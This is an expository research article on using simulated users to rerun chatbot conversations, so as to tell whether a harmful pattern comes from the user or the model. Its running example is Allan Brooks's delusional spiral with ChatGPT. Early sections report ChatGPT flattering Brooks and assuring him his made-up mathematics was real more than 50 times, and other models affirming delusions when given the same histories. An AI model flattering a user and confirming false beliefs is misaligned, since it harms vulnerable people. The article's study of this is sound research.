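# Simulated users as stand-ins for real people in swapped-user replays

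## What a swapped-user replay is and what it can settle

A swapped-user replay is a way to find out whether a behaviour in a conversation between a person and a chatbot comes from the person or the chatbot. The researcher reruns the conversation with the same chatbot and a different user, and checks whether the behaviour recurs. Real people can rarely take part in these reruns, so a second language model (the kind of text-generating system behind the chatbot) usually writes the user's side.

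One case suited to a swapped-user replay began in May 2025, when Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over the next 21 days and some 300 hours, he and ChatGPT developed "Chronoarithmics", a supposed new mathematics that would crack the world's encryption and power a levitation machine. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a syndicated New York Times article, is based on the full chat history. Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT assured him that the work was real.

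ChatGPT's flattery and fifty reassurances suggest that it would have done this with anyone. But it had 700 million weekly users at the time, and most of them did not come to believe they had discovered a new mathematics, so perhaps Brooks would have got there with any chatbot. The 3,000-page transcript fits both readings, because every message in it is partly a reaction to the message before. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) collected conversations of this type, and *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that a statistical model in which the user and the chatbot influence each other fits such logs better than a model with influence in only one direction.

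### Four cells

The target model is the chatbot under study, and the pattern is the behaviour whose source is in question. Here the pattern might be that the chatbot affirms the theory as a genuine discovery. Pairing each of two users, the original and another, with each of two models gives four combinations. The percentages below are invented and show the share of conversations in which the pattern appears.

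| | Original model | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| **Original user** | 80% (the logged pairing) | 30% (model swap) |
| **Other user** | 20% (swapped-user replay) | 10% (both exchanged) |

The user effect is the difference made by swapping the user while keeping the same model. With the original model, it is 80 − 20 = 60 points. The model effect is the difference made by swapping the model while keeping the same user. With the original user, it is 80 − 30 = 50 points. The interaction measures how much each effect depends on the other party. With the other model, the user effect is 30 − 10 = 20 points, so the interaction is 60 − 20 = 40 points. The model effects give the same result, (80 − 30) − (20 − 10) = 40 points.

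With neither the original user nor the original model (the bottom-right cell), the pattern appears in 10% of conversations. Bringing in the original user alone adds 20 points, and bringing in the original model alone adds 10. If the two effects simply added up, the original pair would show the pattern in 40% of conversations, but they show it in 80% (the top-left cell). The other 40 points arise only when this user meets this model, so they can't be assigned to either one. Reporting a user effect of 60 points and a model effect of 50 counts those 40 points twice.

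Very different states of affairs share the same top-left cell:

| What is going on | Original user, original model | Other user, original model | Original user, other model | Other user, other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This model does it with anyone | 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| This user gets there with any chatbot | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Any chatbot does it with anyone | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
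| It takes this user and this model | 80% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A transcript is a single conversation from the first column, usually picked out because it went badly. A swapped-user replay fills in the second column. If the pattern stays at 80% there, the original user was not necessary for it. The pattern could still be something that all current chatbots do, and only a model swap, the third column, can distinguish that from a fault of the target model. Attributing the pattern to the model therefore takes at least three cells, because the pattern has to persist when the user changes and fade when the model changes. The attribution also depends on who the other user is. A sceptical accountant and a lonely physics enthusiast would produce different numbers in the second column, so any user effect is relative to the users the researcher chose for comparison.

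Psychologists who study pairs of people divide behaviour up in much the same way. In their social relations model, which Malloy (2022), in *ARRMA*, sets out, person i's behaviour towards person j is a sum:

X(i,j) = μ + α(i) + β(j) + γ(i,j) + ε

Here μ is the group's average, α(i) is how i behaves towards everybody (the actor effect), β(j) is how everybody behaves towards j (the partner effect), γ(i,j) is how i behaves towards j in particular (the relationship effect), and ε is chance. For a pattern in the chatbot's messages, the chatbot is the actor and the user is the partner, so α, β and γ correspond to the model effect, the user effect and the interaction. The psychologists average over many partners and the table above has only two, but the same logic applies. In either case, nobody can estimate these components from two parties who have responded only to each other. Malloy calls it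 pseudounilaterality when researchers overlook that each side acts on the other.

The interaction between two parties may account for much of the variation in behavior. Alsayed Hasan, Jiwa and colleagues (2026), in *One-size-fits-all or friend-specific?*, brought in 87 groups of four friends, had each pair talk through their current worries, and rated the support that each person gave. General habits of giving support explained 13–22% of the variation. The support a friend tended to draw out of others explained about 10%, and only for emotional support and advice. The particular pair explained 34–62%, although this share also includes the effect of the particular worry under discussion. Chatbots may well treat people more uniformly than friends do, but it would be rash to assume in advance that a pattern comes from the user or the chatbot alone.

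### Fixed-prefix replay and live replay

Researchers can rerun a conversation in two ways, which suit different questions. In a fixed-prefix replay, they show a model the recorded conversation up to some turn and score only its next reply. For the following turn they go back to the recording, so nothing the model wrote carries forward. In a live replay, the conversation starts afresh, and each party answers what the other has just said.

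The reporters in DT Next tried a small fixed-prefix replay of the Brooks case, swapping the model. They gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of fewer than 20 messages and asked for the next reply. Both models responded much as ChatGPT had, regardless of where in the conversation they started. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and had not eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthrough and encouraged him to eat. But when Brooks eventually described the theory to Gemini in a new chat, it estimated the chance that the theory was true at close to 0%, which ended the episode.

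Neither result settles whether ChatGPT was at fault or any chatbot would have done the same. The excerpts show how Gemini continues a story that ChatGPT had helped to write, and the new chat shows how Gemini judges a finished story all at once. Nobody had Gemini and Brooks start from pi and build up the story turn by turn, as the model-swap cell requires.

Fixed-prefix replays separate models from one another. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) gave five models the same escalating delusional history. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro gave riskier replies and tended to get worse as the history grew, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant gave safer replies and grew more cautious. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, apply the method to 589 histories from people who report harm. But the score always depends partly on the history. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond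 Borrowed Histories*, measured this effect. They took five long conversations between people and role-playing chatbots, kept every user message, and wrote a better and a worse version of the chatbot's earlier messages. Four other models then continued from each version. Their mean score rose by about 0.21 on a five-point scale after the better history and fell by about 0.13 after the worse one. These shifts are modest, and they come entirely from text that the tested models did not write.

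A fixed prefix is of little help in swapping the user, because it consists of the original user's messages and the replies to them, and both have to change.

An easy compromise for the model swap would be to resend the user's recorded messages one at a time and let the new model write all of its own replies. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) deliberately uses recorded messages in this way, because when the user's messages are fixed, a change in the outcome must come from the assistant's side of the history. The design leaves out any effect that depends on the user adapting to what the assistant says. That is useful for some questions, but in a case like Brooks's, we mostly want to know how the user adapts.

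Recorded messages can also stop making sense when the replies before them change. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026), which replays sessions between programmers and coding agents, gives the example of a user who scolds the agent for committing a code change too early. If a new agent waits, the scolding refers to nothing. The same would happen early in the Brooks transcript, where ChatGPT called one of Brooks's first remarks "incredibly insightful". If a new chatbot called it a familiar idea instead, the recorded messages would soon show his excitement about praise that the new chatbot never gave.

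Kim and colleagues also tested a simulated user that chooses when to send each recorded message but has to stay close to the recorded content and order. Once the new agent left the recorded path, this simulator mostly had nothing fitting to say, so it accepted the work or told the agent to continue. At least one such passive turn occurred in 96% of its replays, compared with under 6% for the simulator they built to respond freely. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* that once the agent behaves differently, the recording no longer determines what the user should say. The replay then needs an invented message that fits both the original user and the new conversation.

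There are exceptions. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) compared scripted with live conversations and found a significant difference in only 4 of 12 comparisons. The scripted conversations cost a fraction as much. A translation system passes on what people say and adds little of its own, which may be why the next scripted line usually still fits. A scripted line is less likely to fit when the chatbot's replies steer the conversation.

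### The user simulator

A user simulator is a language model that writes the user's side of a conversation. Earlier simulators followed hand-written rules. In the 2000s, researchers tested the telephone and booking systems they built against agenda-based simulators, which had a goal (such as finding a cheap Italian restaurant), a stack of things still to mention, and rules for what to say next. These programs were predictable and easy to inspect, but they could talk only about the task their rules covered.

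A modern simulator can be little more than a prompt. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) prints one that contains the user's goal, some demographic facts, the conversation so far, and a keyword to send once the goal is met. It ends with an instruction to write only the next user message. Most simulators elaborate on these parts. The description of the user's goals, traits and style is called the profile. In Zhou and colleagues' replays, it covers what the user wants made, the constraints on it, and the user's preferences, persona and conditions for stopping.

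In Zhou and colleagues' version, a replay opens with the original user's first message, word for word, and the target model answers. Before each later user turn, the simulator reads its profile, the new conversation and the state of the work, then either writes the next message or ends the conversation, which is limited to 30 user turns. Someone then scores the finished transcript for the pattern. Any one run may be a fluke, so each percentage in the table requires many runs. This repetition is one advantage of simulated users, because a real user like Brooks, who now campaigns for AI safety measures, can't return to the state of mind he was in when he asked about pi.

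Some simulators keep part of the old rule-based design. In *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model first reads the chatbot's last message and notes what the chatbot did, asked or got wrong. Fixed rules then determine how the simulated user responds, for instance by correcting the chatbot, supplying a missing fact or moving on. Finally, a language model puts that response into words. Chen and colleagues found that a simulator without such rules could drift from its scenario or reveal facts too early.

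The simulator replaces both the user's wording and the user's decisions about what to reveal, when to object, whether to believe the answer and when to leave. The pattern in the Brooks case depended on these decisions.

### The simulator as a suspect

The obvious precaution is a same-model replay, in which a simulated copy of the logged user talks live with the original target model and the researcher checks whether the logged pattern returns. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, do this with 483 episodes in which people worked through airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Before relying on the simulator for agents that no person has tried, they check whether the agent succeeds and fails in the same episodes with the copies as it did with the people.

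The same-model replay also keeps the comparison fair. In the invented example, the pattern might appear in 80% of conversations with the real user, 50% with that user's simulated copy, and 20% with a different simulated user. Comparing the first number with the last gives a user effect of 60 points, but half of that drop appeared when a simulator replaced the person, before the researcher had changed who the user was meant to be. The usable comparison is between the two simulated users, which gives 30 points. The simulator may not have caused all of the drop from 80% to 50%, since logs selected for bad behaviour tend to look milder on any rerun. If the pattern does not return with the copy, its absence with another simulated user is little evidence that changing the user removed it.

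Even a successful same-model replay doesn't solve the main problem, which is that the simulated user is itself a chatbot with a chatbot's habits. Zhu and colleagues observed that ordinary language models write in a conspicuously literary way when told to play the user, and they cite other studies that found such users wordy, assistant-like and unrealistically patient. A patient, agreeable simulator might go along with a grand theory from the target model when most people would have left the conversation. The researcher would then blame the target model alone for a pattern that both chatbots produced. A simulator that keeps steering the conversation back to the facts would make the same target model look safe.

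*Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of a result can come from the simulator. Four models played the user and four played the assistant, with the same personas and opening situations throughout. The study measured how often the simulated user treated the assistant as having a mind, for example by confiding in it or asking what it thinks. The rate ranged from 32.2% to 35.4% of user messages depending on the assistant model, and from 17.8% to 52.9% depending on the user model. The user model would be expected to matter more, since the behavior occurs in the user's own messages, and the simulators that wrote longer messages also scored higher. Even so, replacing one simulator with another changed the rate by up to 35 points while the personas stayed the same.

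Replacing real people with simulated users can even reverse a study's conclusion. In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same job negotiations and sales or advice conversations in 2,000 simulations and with 290 people. The user's personality was a leading influence on how the simulated conversations went, but with people the AI's properties mattered much more, above all whether it showed its reasoning. A researcher with only the simulations would have attributed to the users much of what depended on the AI among real people. The sample may explain part of this difference. Half the simulated users were agreeable and half disagreeable by design, while only 25 of the 290 participants scored low on agreeableness, too few to reveal much about that trait. Extraversion was better balanced, with 118 participants scoring high and 172 low.

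## Writing the simulated user's persona and goals from a real log

A same-model replay needs a simulated copy of the logged user, and the log is often the only source for it. The easy method is to have a language model describe the user from the whole log, then paste that description into the simulator's prompt as the profile. But the log shows a person responding to one particular chatbot. A description of how Allan Brooks wrote after two weeks with ChatGPT partly describes ChatGPT's effect on him. The profile needs enough detail to reproduce this user rather than an average one, yet any detail from late in the log may reflect the original chatbot's influence.

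### How much to describe

The thinnest profile contains only a goal, such as understanding pi. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, argue that a simulator fills the gaps in such a profile with generic behaviour, so simulated users with the same goal all behave alike. A thin profile also leaves room for user drift, in which the simulated user implicitly becomes someone else when the experimental condition changes. Mehri and colleagues also criticize demographic details, which give only indirect clues to how somebody behaves in a chat and invite stereotypes. For example, how Brooks would react to learning that his idea was not new can't be predicted from the fact that he was a recruiter near Toronto.

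Mehri and colleagues tested what a description of behaviour adds, using 147 people with at least two logged conversations each. The simulator had to reproduce one of a person's conversations, the target. It received the task from that conversation, either alone or with a description of how a stranger had behaved, how the same person had behaved in another conversation, or how that person had behaved in the target conversation. A judge model scored how closely the simulated user behaved like the real one. Even the description of a stranger helped, apparently because it gave the simulator something concrete to do besides acting like an assistant. With trained profile writers, the description from the person's other conversation did somewhat better than the description of a stranger. The description from the target conversation did much better still.

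That last gap is hard to interpret. People do behave differently from one task to the next, and a description of the right conversation captures this, but it also captures how the conversation went. We can't tell the two apart from the score.

Style is easier to copy. Kim and colleagues use ordinary code to measure habits in the user's typed messages: their usual length, whether sentences start with a capital, how sentences end, and whether the user writes "please". Each habit becomes a fixed sentence in the profile. On their recorded coding sessions, this raised the similarity between simulated and real replies from 46.9 to 49.1 out of 100, with nearly all of the gain in style rather than content.

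Ordinary language models are rather poor at writing a full profile, so Mehri and colleagues trained a small model, UserRepGen-4B, for this task alone. During training, the model writes a profile from a log, and a simulator uses it to play the user in a conversation with an assistant. A judge compares the simulated user with the real one and lists what went wrong. The model then writes a corrected profile and is trained to produce that version directly from the log. On 700 test conversations, simulations based on its profiles averaged 4.95 out of 10 for fidelity, against 3.90 with profiles from the much larger GPT-5.5 and 3.41 with profiles from the small model before training. The judge and human raters preferred the same simulation in 88 of 100 pairs.

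The learned profiles contain fewer adjectives such as "curious" and more observable habits, including things the user does not do, like commenting on an answer before moving to the next question. Profiles written by hand would benefit from the same approach. But the training rewards resemblance to the log however the profile achieves it, which is a problem for attributing a pattern. The instructions for correcting a profile ask for the approximate number of turns and the overall course of the interaction. A simulator told to continue for 200 turns will probably do so with any chatbot, although the researcher may have wanted to know whether the conversation would have ended after ten turns with a different one.

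### Look-ahead bias

A profile has look-ahead bias when it contains information from later in the logged conversation. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an annotator who reads customer-support logs and labels some users "easily frustrated". If the agent in those logs gave useless answers, it caused the frustration. A simulator with this label may then write angry messages to a new agent whose answers are perfect, making the new agent look as bad as the old one.

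Their formal account starts from the fact that a real user's next message can depend on who they are and on everything said so far, but not on replies the agent has yet to give. A label drawn from the complete conversation does depend on those replies. When the simulator uses that label to write message three, it is using information from later messages, such as message thirty. In principle, the remedy is a profile that contains only what was settled before the conversation began.

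The first theorem gives the size of the error. Let z be the label, h the conversation so far, u the user's new message and a the agent's reply to it. For any complete conversation,

simulated probability ÷ true probability = average over z of ∏ P(z | h, u) / P(z | h, u, a)

where the product runs over the turns, and the average over the labels an annotator might give that conversation. The top of each fraction is the chance that the user will end up with label z, judged just before the agent replies. The bottom is the same chance judged just after. If the reply makes no difference to the label, the fraction is 1. This is always so for a trait that the user had beforehand and the agent couldn't see except through the user's messages. If the reply makes frustration more likely, the fraction for "frustrated" falls below 1, and such errors multiply over the conversation. Both chances refer to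 the agent in the original logs. The agent under test appears nowhere on the right-hand side, so improving it does nothing to reduce the bias.

Tennenholtz and colleagues illustrate this with a shopping agent. A user makes a vague request, the agent recommends one of two items, and the user buys it or leaves. Real users buy item 1 in 80% of the cases where it is recommended, and item 0 in 20%. The old agent recommended each item half the time, so half of its users bought something. An annotator labels each logged user "buyer" or "non-buyer". The simulator learns to play both types in the proportions of the log, and its buyers buy whichever item the agent recommends.

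| | Real users who buy | Simulated users who buy |
|---|---|---|
| After item 1 | 80% | 50% |
| After item 0 | 20% | 50% |
| Old agent (each item half the time) | 50% | 50% |
| New agent (always item 1) | 80% | 50% |

The new agent is much better, but the simulation shows no improvement. The same result follows from the theorem. The chance of the label "buyer" was 0.5 before the recommendation and 0.8 after a recommendation of item 1, so a purchase after item 1 appears in simulation only 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 times as often as it should.

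The third row shows a problem with relying on a same-model replay. With the old agent, the simulated purchase rate exactly matches the real one, so a researcher who compared only the overall rates would accept this simulator, even though its purchases are unrelated to what the agent recommends.

In the example, the label fully determines the outcome, but a second theorem covers weaker labels when the new agent differs from the old one. Another small case from the paper illustrates this. Half of all users ask for A and half for B. A lenient agent satisfies everyone who asks for A and half of those who ask for B, while a strict agent satisfies half of those who ask for A and a tenth of those who ask for B. Two in three of the lenient agent's satisfied users had asked for A, compared with five in six of the strict agent's. "A satisfied user" therefore means a different mix of people depending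 on the agent. A simulator that learned the label from the lenient agent's logs will ask for A two times in three, whichever agent it talks to.

A researcher correcting for this with the strict agent would have to count each conversation that opens with A 1.25 times and each one that opens with B 0.5 times. These weights have a variance of 0.125. Each further turn multiplies the weight by another factor, and by the theorem, if each turn adds a variance of at least η, the total after T turns is at least (1 + η)^T − 1. With η = 0.125, that is 0.8 after five turns and 9.5 after twenty. By then a few heavily weighted conversations would dominate any corrected average. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this controllability collapse, and stress that it would affect even a simulator that wrote flawless text.

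### What the bias does to conversations

They first looked for these effects in WildChat, a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Some simulators received a summary of the whole original conversation, including how it progressed. The table shows the average number of turns, the share of conversations with highly detailed requests, and the share in which the user refined a request step by step.

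| | Turns | Highly detailed | Step-by-step refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 4.31 | 11.5% | 48.4% |
| Trained simulator, no profile | 3.55 | 11.3% | 32.3% |
| Trained simulator, whole-conversation summary | 7.37 | 24.5% | 28.7% |
| Prompted simulator, whole-conversation summary | 8.62 | 41.2% | 17.8% |
| The same, told to keep it short | 4.45 | 38.2% | 19.5% |
| Trained simulator, state updated turn by turn | 4.78 | 21.1% | 30.2% |

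The simulators given summaries talked for much longer than people do and tended to put everything the user would eventually want into the first request. In one of the paper's shopping examples, a real customer starts by asking for fashionable winter boots, and only objects to over-the-knee boots after seeing some. The simulated customer starts by specifying colour, height, a price limit and waterproofing. The real customer's view on height was a response to what the shop had shown, but in the summary it became a preference held from the start. An instruction to be brief corrected the number of turns but barely reduced this problem.

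Look-ahead bias doesn't explain everything in the table. The simulator without any profile had no future information to leak, yet it also refined its requests much less often than people did (32.3% against 48.4%), so most of the trained simulators' shortfall on that measure must have another cause. The turn-by-turn version, which Tennenholtz and colleagues propose as a remedy, fixes less of the problem than they suggest. Its conversations are nearly the right length, but it writes highly detailed requests almost twice as often as people do.

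For the second theorem, the researchers needed agents that the simulator had not been trained on. They paid people to shop for clothes with assistants of different personalities, trained simulators on some of these conversations, and tested them with four new assistants. With one of the four, which was extremely terse, the standard simulator wrote 25.4 words per turn, while real shoppers wrote 11.7.

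The researchers also compared how much the total word count varied between conversations. In conversations of six or more turns, the variance among standard simulated users was 7.19 times that among people. The 95% interval runs from 1.18 to 16.27, so the true ratio might be far smaller. When the simulator was given a turn-by-turn state and a description of the new assistant, the ratio was 1.07. Estimating the variance of the correction weights directly gives a firmer result. That variance rose from 0.24 at two turns to 5.14 at five for the standard simulator, and from 0.02 to 0.05 for the one given the state and description. A repeat with a different family of models gave 3.81 for the standard simulator and 0.11 for the other at five turns.

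### Three remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to restrict the profile to traits and goals that the user had before the conversation. The researcher can then no longer specify an outcome. To study how a chatbot handles a frustrated user, for example, they can only simulate someone with little patience and see whether frustration develops. Even trait-like items can reflect the outcome of a conversation if whoever writes the profile has read it. Tennenholtz and colleagues applied this remedy to WildChat using "cognitive profiles" with items such as expertise and need for guidance, but the model that wrote them had read the complete conversations. Simulators trained on these profiles averaged 5.19 turns, which was better than 7.37 but still too long.

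A second remedy replaces the fixed label with a state that changes during the conversation. Before each message, the simulator records the user's current mood, mental effort and intention, then writes the message to match. Annotators preparing the training data see the conversation only up to the turn they are labelling, so their labels can't include information from later turns. However, the researcher cannot control the state, because it depends on how the conversation develops.

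A researcher can regain some control by setting the user's starting state and the rules for changing it in advance. For example, repeated misunderstandings might use up the user's patience. Tennenholtz and colleagues tried this with the four new shopping assistants. Simulators labeled "ends frustrated" became frustrated in 75–78% of conversations with every assistant, although only 8–13% of real shoppers did. With a low-patience rule, 38.6% became frustrated with a dry, long-winded expert and 9.8% with a sympathetic listener. Nobody recruited real shoppers with low patience, so we don't know whether 38.6% is accurate. But a profile with average reactions stayed within five points of the real rate for each assistant, and the low-patience results at least depend on how the assistant behaves. Researchers who can't train a model can also use this method, because it needs only one prompt to update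 the state and another to write the message.

The third remedy keeps the whole-conversation label and also tells the simulator about the new agent, through the agent's instructions or a summary of its behaviour. In training, the simulator learns what the label means with different agents. This remedy preserves the most control but removes the least bias. It reduced the variance of the correction weights at five turns from 5.14 to 0.94, while the turn-by-turn state alone reduced it to 0.14. It also gives the simulated user knowledge of the chatbot that a real newcomer would lack. Because it requires logs from many agents, a researcher with a single troubling log can hardly use it.

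### Scripts and intent models

Two designs based on programmers' sessions with coding agents take much more from the log than a trait profile does. Both attach conditions to what they take, to avoid the bias.

The first is a conditional script. For *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started from 11,260 recorded sessions and kept the 109 that they could rebuild as self-contained tasks. For each task, the simulator's prompt lists the user's later requests and corrections and when each one applies. After every turn by the new agent, the simulator reads a summary of what the agent did and chooses among five actions: stay silent, ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement, or ask it to look at something outside the conversation. Silence is the default and doesn't use up recorded messages.

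Wu and colleagues want different agents to face the same user with the same demands, so they also check how much of the original user's intent reached each agent. Their score gives 70% of the weight to how completely the simulator repeated the user's requests and 30% to whether it stayed within them. If one agent's score is much lower than the others', that agent may have been given a different task.

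With this design, the simulated user turned passive in nearly all of Kim and colleagues' replays. If the new agent makes a mistake the original agent never made, the script has no message for it, and the simulator falls back on its default behavior.

Kim and colleagues' alternative, SWE-WhatIf, goes one step further back, from what the user said to why. Its intent model has three parts:

- Intents are the outcomes or pieces of information that the user wanted.
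- Criteria define what would satisfy each intent.
- Conditions describe what led the user to raise an intent, or to drop it.

One language model drafts the intent model from the full session, a second looks for faults, and a third revises it. The rules forbid criteria that demand the original agent's solution, unless the user asked for that solution or explicitly accepted it. In one session, a user wanted a command to print its help text when someone used it wrongly. A reviewer of the change then suggested adding a short hint to explain why the help text appears, and the user asked for the hint. An ordinary summary would list the hint among the user's goals, and a simulator might request it in the first message. The intent model makes the request conditional on a review suggesting the hint.

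During a replay, the simulator takes three steps after each agent turn. First, a language model judges which criteria the agent has met and which conditions have come true. Then the simulator updates the state of every intent by fixed rules. An intent is blocked until its conditions hold, then open until the simulated user mentions it, and then raised. It can also be dropped if it no longer applies, or abandoned after four turns without progress. Finally, a language model picks from the open and unsatisfied intents and writes a message in the user's style.

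In one replay of the help-text session, the new agent's patch also printed the help text when someone used the command correctly. This failed one of the criteria, so the simulated user asked for a fix. The later review didn't suggest adding a hint, so the simulated user never asked for one. In another replay with the same agent, the review did suggest a hint, and the simulated user then asked for it.

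Kim and colleagues ran three tests on 89 sessions. In the replication test, each simulator received the real conversation up to some point and wrote the user's next message, and a judge model rated how similar it was to the real one. SWE-WhatIf scored 53.2 out of 100 and the SWE-Together script scored 51.3, even though the script's prompt contained the real messages. When the simulators wrote three messages in a row, the scores were 44.9 and 40.4. A simulator with the same intents and criteria, but no conditions or persona instructions, scored 26.3 on single messages. It typically stated all its requests at the start.

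The robustness test used paraphrased sessions with some of the user's messages merged, to check whether a simulator depended on the exact wording. SWE-WhatIf and the script scored about the same, averaging 45.1 and 44.7 respectively.

The adaptation test bears most directly on attribution. From each session, the researchers listed the agent's actions that the real user had objected to. They told one new agent to repeat these actions and a second to avoid them. A simulator that reacts as the user did should make the task easier for the second agent. The score for each replay was the share of the user's goals that the agent met, multiplied by (real messages + 1) / (simulated messages + 1), so an agent lost points if it needed more messages than the real user had sent. With SWE-WhatIf, the second agent won 66.3% of comparisons, where 50% would be chance. With the script it won 55.6%, which is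 not significantly different from chance. In a quarter of the scripted tasks, the second agent met more goals but needed more messages.

These results favour conditions over recorded words, but SWE-WhatIf does not fully reproduce the user. Its score of 53.2 corresponds to about 3 on the judge's five-point scale. In roughly half of its replays, the simulated user asked for work that the real user never wanted, slightly more often than with the script. Sixteen people read replays of their own sessions and marked 49% of the simulated messages as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them.

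### Profiles for spiral logs

A user who wants a bug fixed in a coding session usually wanted that before the agent said anything, but what a user most conspicuously wants at the end of a delusional spiral may be something they didn't want at the start. In a persona, "Believes he has made a discovery" reads like a character trait, but in a case like Brooks's it may be the outcome under investigation.

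Suppose a researcher puts that line in the profile. The simulated copy is convinced of the theory when it talks to the original chatbot, so the same-model replay appears to succeed. It is just as convinced when it talks to a different chatbot, which suggests that this user would be convinced with any chatbot. Another simulated user, whose profile lacks the line, stays sensible with the original chatbot. Together, the results seem to show that the user was to blame, but that one line in the profile may explain all three.

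An intent model wouldn't automatically prevent this. Kim and colleagues assume that a user accepted any outcome they did not object to, which is reasonable for a working piece of code. In a spiral log, the same assumption could lead the model to count the chatbot's flattery as something the user required. The simulator would then keep asking for flattery until a new chatbot supplied it.

A workable rule is that each line of the profile must be something a person could have written before the chatbot's first reply. The best sources are the user's opening messages, earlier conversations on other subjects, and anything the person wrote elsewhere. Whoever drafts the profile, human or language model, should not see the rest of the log. If the replay keeps the first 20 messages unchanged and starts from there, the profile may draw on those messages but nothing later.

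Take an invented log in which a bookkeeper asks why planets stay in their orbits and, some 200 messages later, announces a new theory of gravity. A language model that reads the whole log might produce this profile:

> You are a bookkeeper who believes you have discovered a new theory of gravity. You are excited and increasingly obsessive. You see the assistant as your research partner and trust its judgement. You ask for reassurance but dismiss criticism. You write long messages and keep the conversation going for about 200 turns.

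Nearly every line could be the chatbot's work. The belief, the obsession and the trust all developed during the conversation. The length of the conversation depended on both parties. "Dismisses criticism" may rest on one weak objection that the chatbot raised on day ten and withdrew a message later. A corrected profile uses the first few messages and some older chats about cooking and tax:

> You are a bookkeeper with school-level physics. You saw a documentary about the planets and want to know why they stay in their orbits. You start with no theory of your own. You write one or two short, informal sentences at a time and like to offer your own comparisons. If the assistant corrects you, you ask why. If an answer is too technical, you ask for a simpler one. You stop when your question is answered or you lose interest.

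The second profile is less detailed, and Mehri and colleagues' results suggest that adding behaviour from other conversations will bring the simulator only modestly closer to the person. Older chats with the same chatbot may also reflect some of its influence. The rule is also an extrapolation, because Tennenholtz and colleagues and Kim and colleagues worked with general, shopping and coding conversations.

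The corrected profile leaves out how this user responds to praise, which is the hardest line to write. The old chats about tax contain no examples, and the spiral log contains hundreds, but most come from after the user had changed. The user's first reaction to praise in the log is probably the best evidence. A researcher can write it as a rule that includes the chatbot's action, such as "If the assistant calls your idea original, you ask what makes it original," and run the replay with that line, without it, and with a more sceptical version. If the theory of gravity appears in only one of the three, the result depends on a guess about the user that can't be confirmed from the log.

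## Choosing the language model that plays the user

The bookkeeper's profile describes a user who writes short, informal sentences and leaves once the question is answered. Many language models won't keep this up for long, because their developers trained them to play the assistant. Developers first train a model to continue text of all kinds, which produces a base model. They then train it to give helpful answers, which produces an assistant model like the one behind ChatGPT.

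A researcher can prompt an assistant model to play the user, alter that model's internal activity as it writes, use a base model, or train a model on messages from real users. Prompting is the most common choice, since it needs no training and works with any chatbot.

### Prompted assistant models

An assistant model is good at following a profile and keeping the facts of a task straight, but it also has assistant bias, the tendency to stay helpful, cooperative and on task while playing a user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) measured this with two tests. In one, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the chatbot says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, offered an answer in 61% of cases. In the other, the chatbot fails to answer a question and suggests a different topic. GPT-4o kept to its question only 71%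 of the time. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did better in both tests, so a stronger assistant is not necessarily a more convincing user. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of 31 simulators with 451 people that supports the same conclusion.

The second trap is more worrying for attribution, because a simulated user that readily accepts a change of subject might also follow a chatbot from a question about pi to a new mathematics.

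Newer assistant models still have these habits. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, simulated conversations for 2,000 tasks taken from WildChat. In conversations of up to six turns, real users stated 56% of their requirements in the first message, while two assistant models prompted to play the user stated 70–77%. GPT-5.6-Sol was the most natural of the prompted models, yet only 10.2% of its conversations passed as real with at least one of three programs trained to recognise simulated text. For the simplest tasks, which had a single requirement, the figure was 36%.

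### Moods written by hand and habits taken from logs

The prompt can tell the simulator to show behaviour it otherwise lacks, such as anger or impatience, but Zhu, Tan and colleagues found that models overdo such instructions in different ways. When told that the user was extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o just wrote that it was really upset.

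The customer-service benchmark τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, includes many instructions of this type. GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with these instructions and 514 without them. Removing them from the retail tasks made the agent more successful with all six simulators, raising its average success rate from 61.4% to 68.4%. The average barely changed in the airline tasks. A phrase like "increasingly obsessive" in a profile would probably produce a different person with each simulator.

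Zhu, Tan and colleagues instead extracted 7,275 profiles from the messages of real WildChat users. Each profile lists up to 15 commands, with quotations that show how far to take them. For instance, a command to hesitate with "hmm" comes with messages in which the user did so. GPT-4o then played the user in replays of 600 conversations, with and without a profile, and a judge model evaluated whether the simulated user matched the real one.

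| Share judged to match | Task only | With profile |
|---|---|---|
| Personality and mood | 7.2% | 39.0% |
| Wording and spelling | 6.2% | 26.2% |
| How the user shares information | 7.7% | 36.0% |
| Pace and order | 6.5% | 32.0% |
| Knowledge of the subject | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| Average | 24.2% | 45.3% |

The knowledge row raises both averages. On the other four rows, profiles increased the match rate from about 7% to 33%. This is a large gain, but the simulator was still judged not to match about two times in three.

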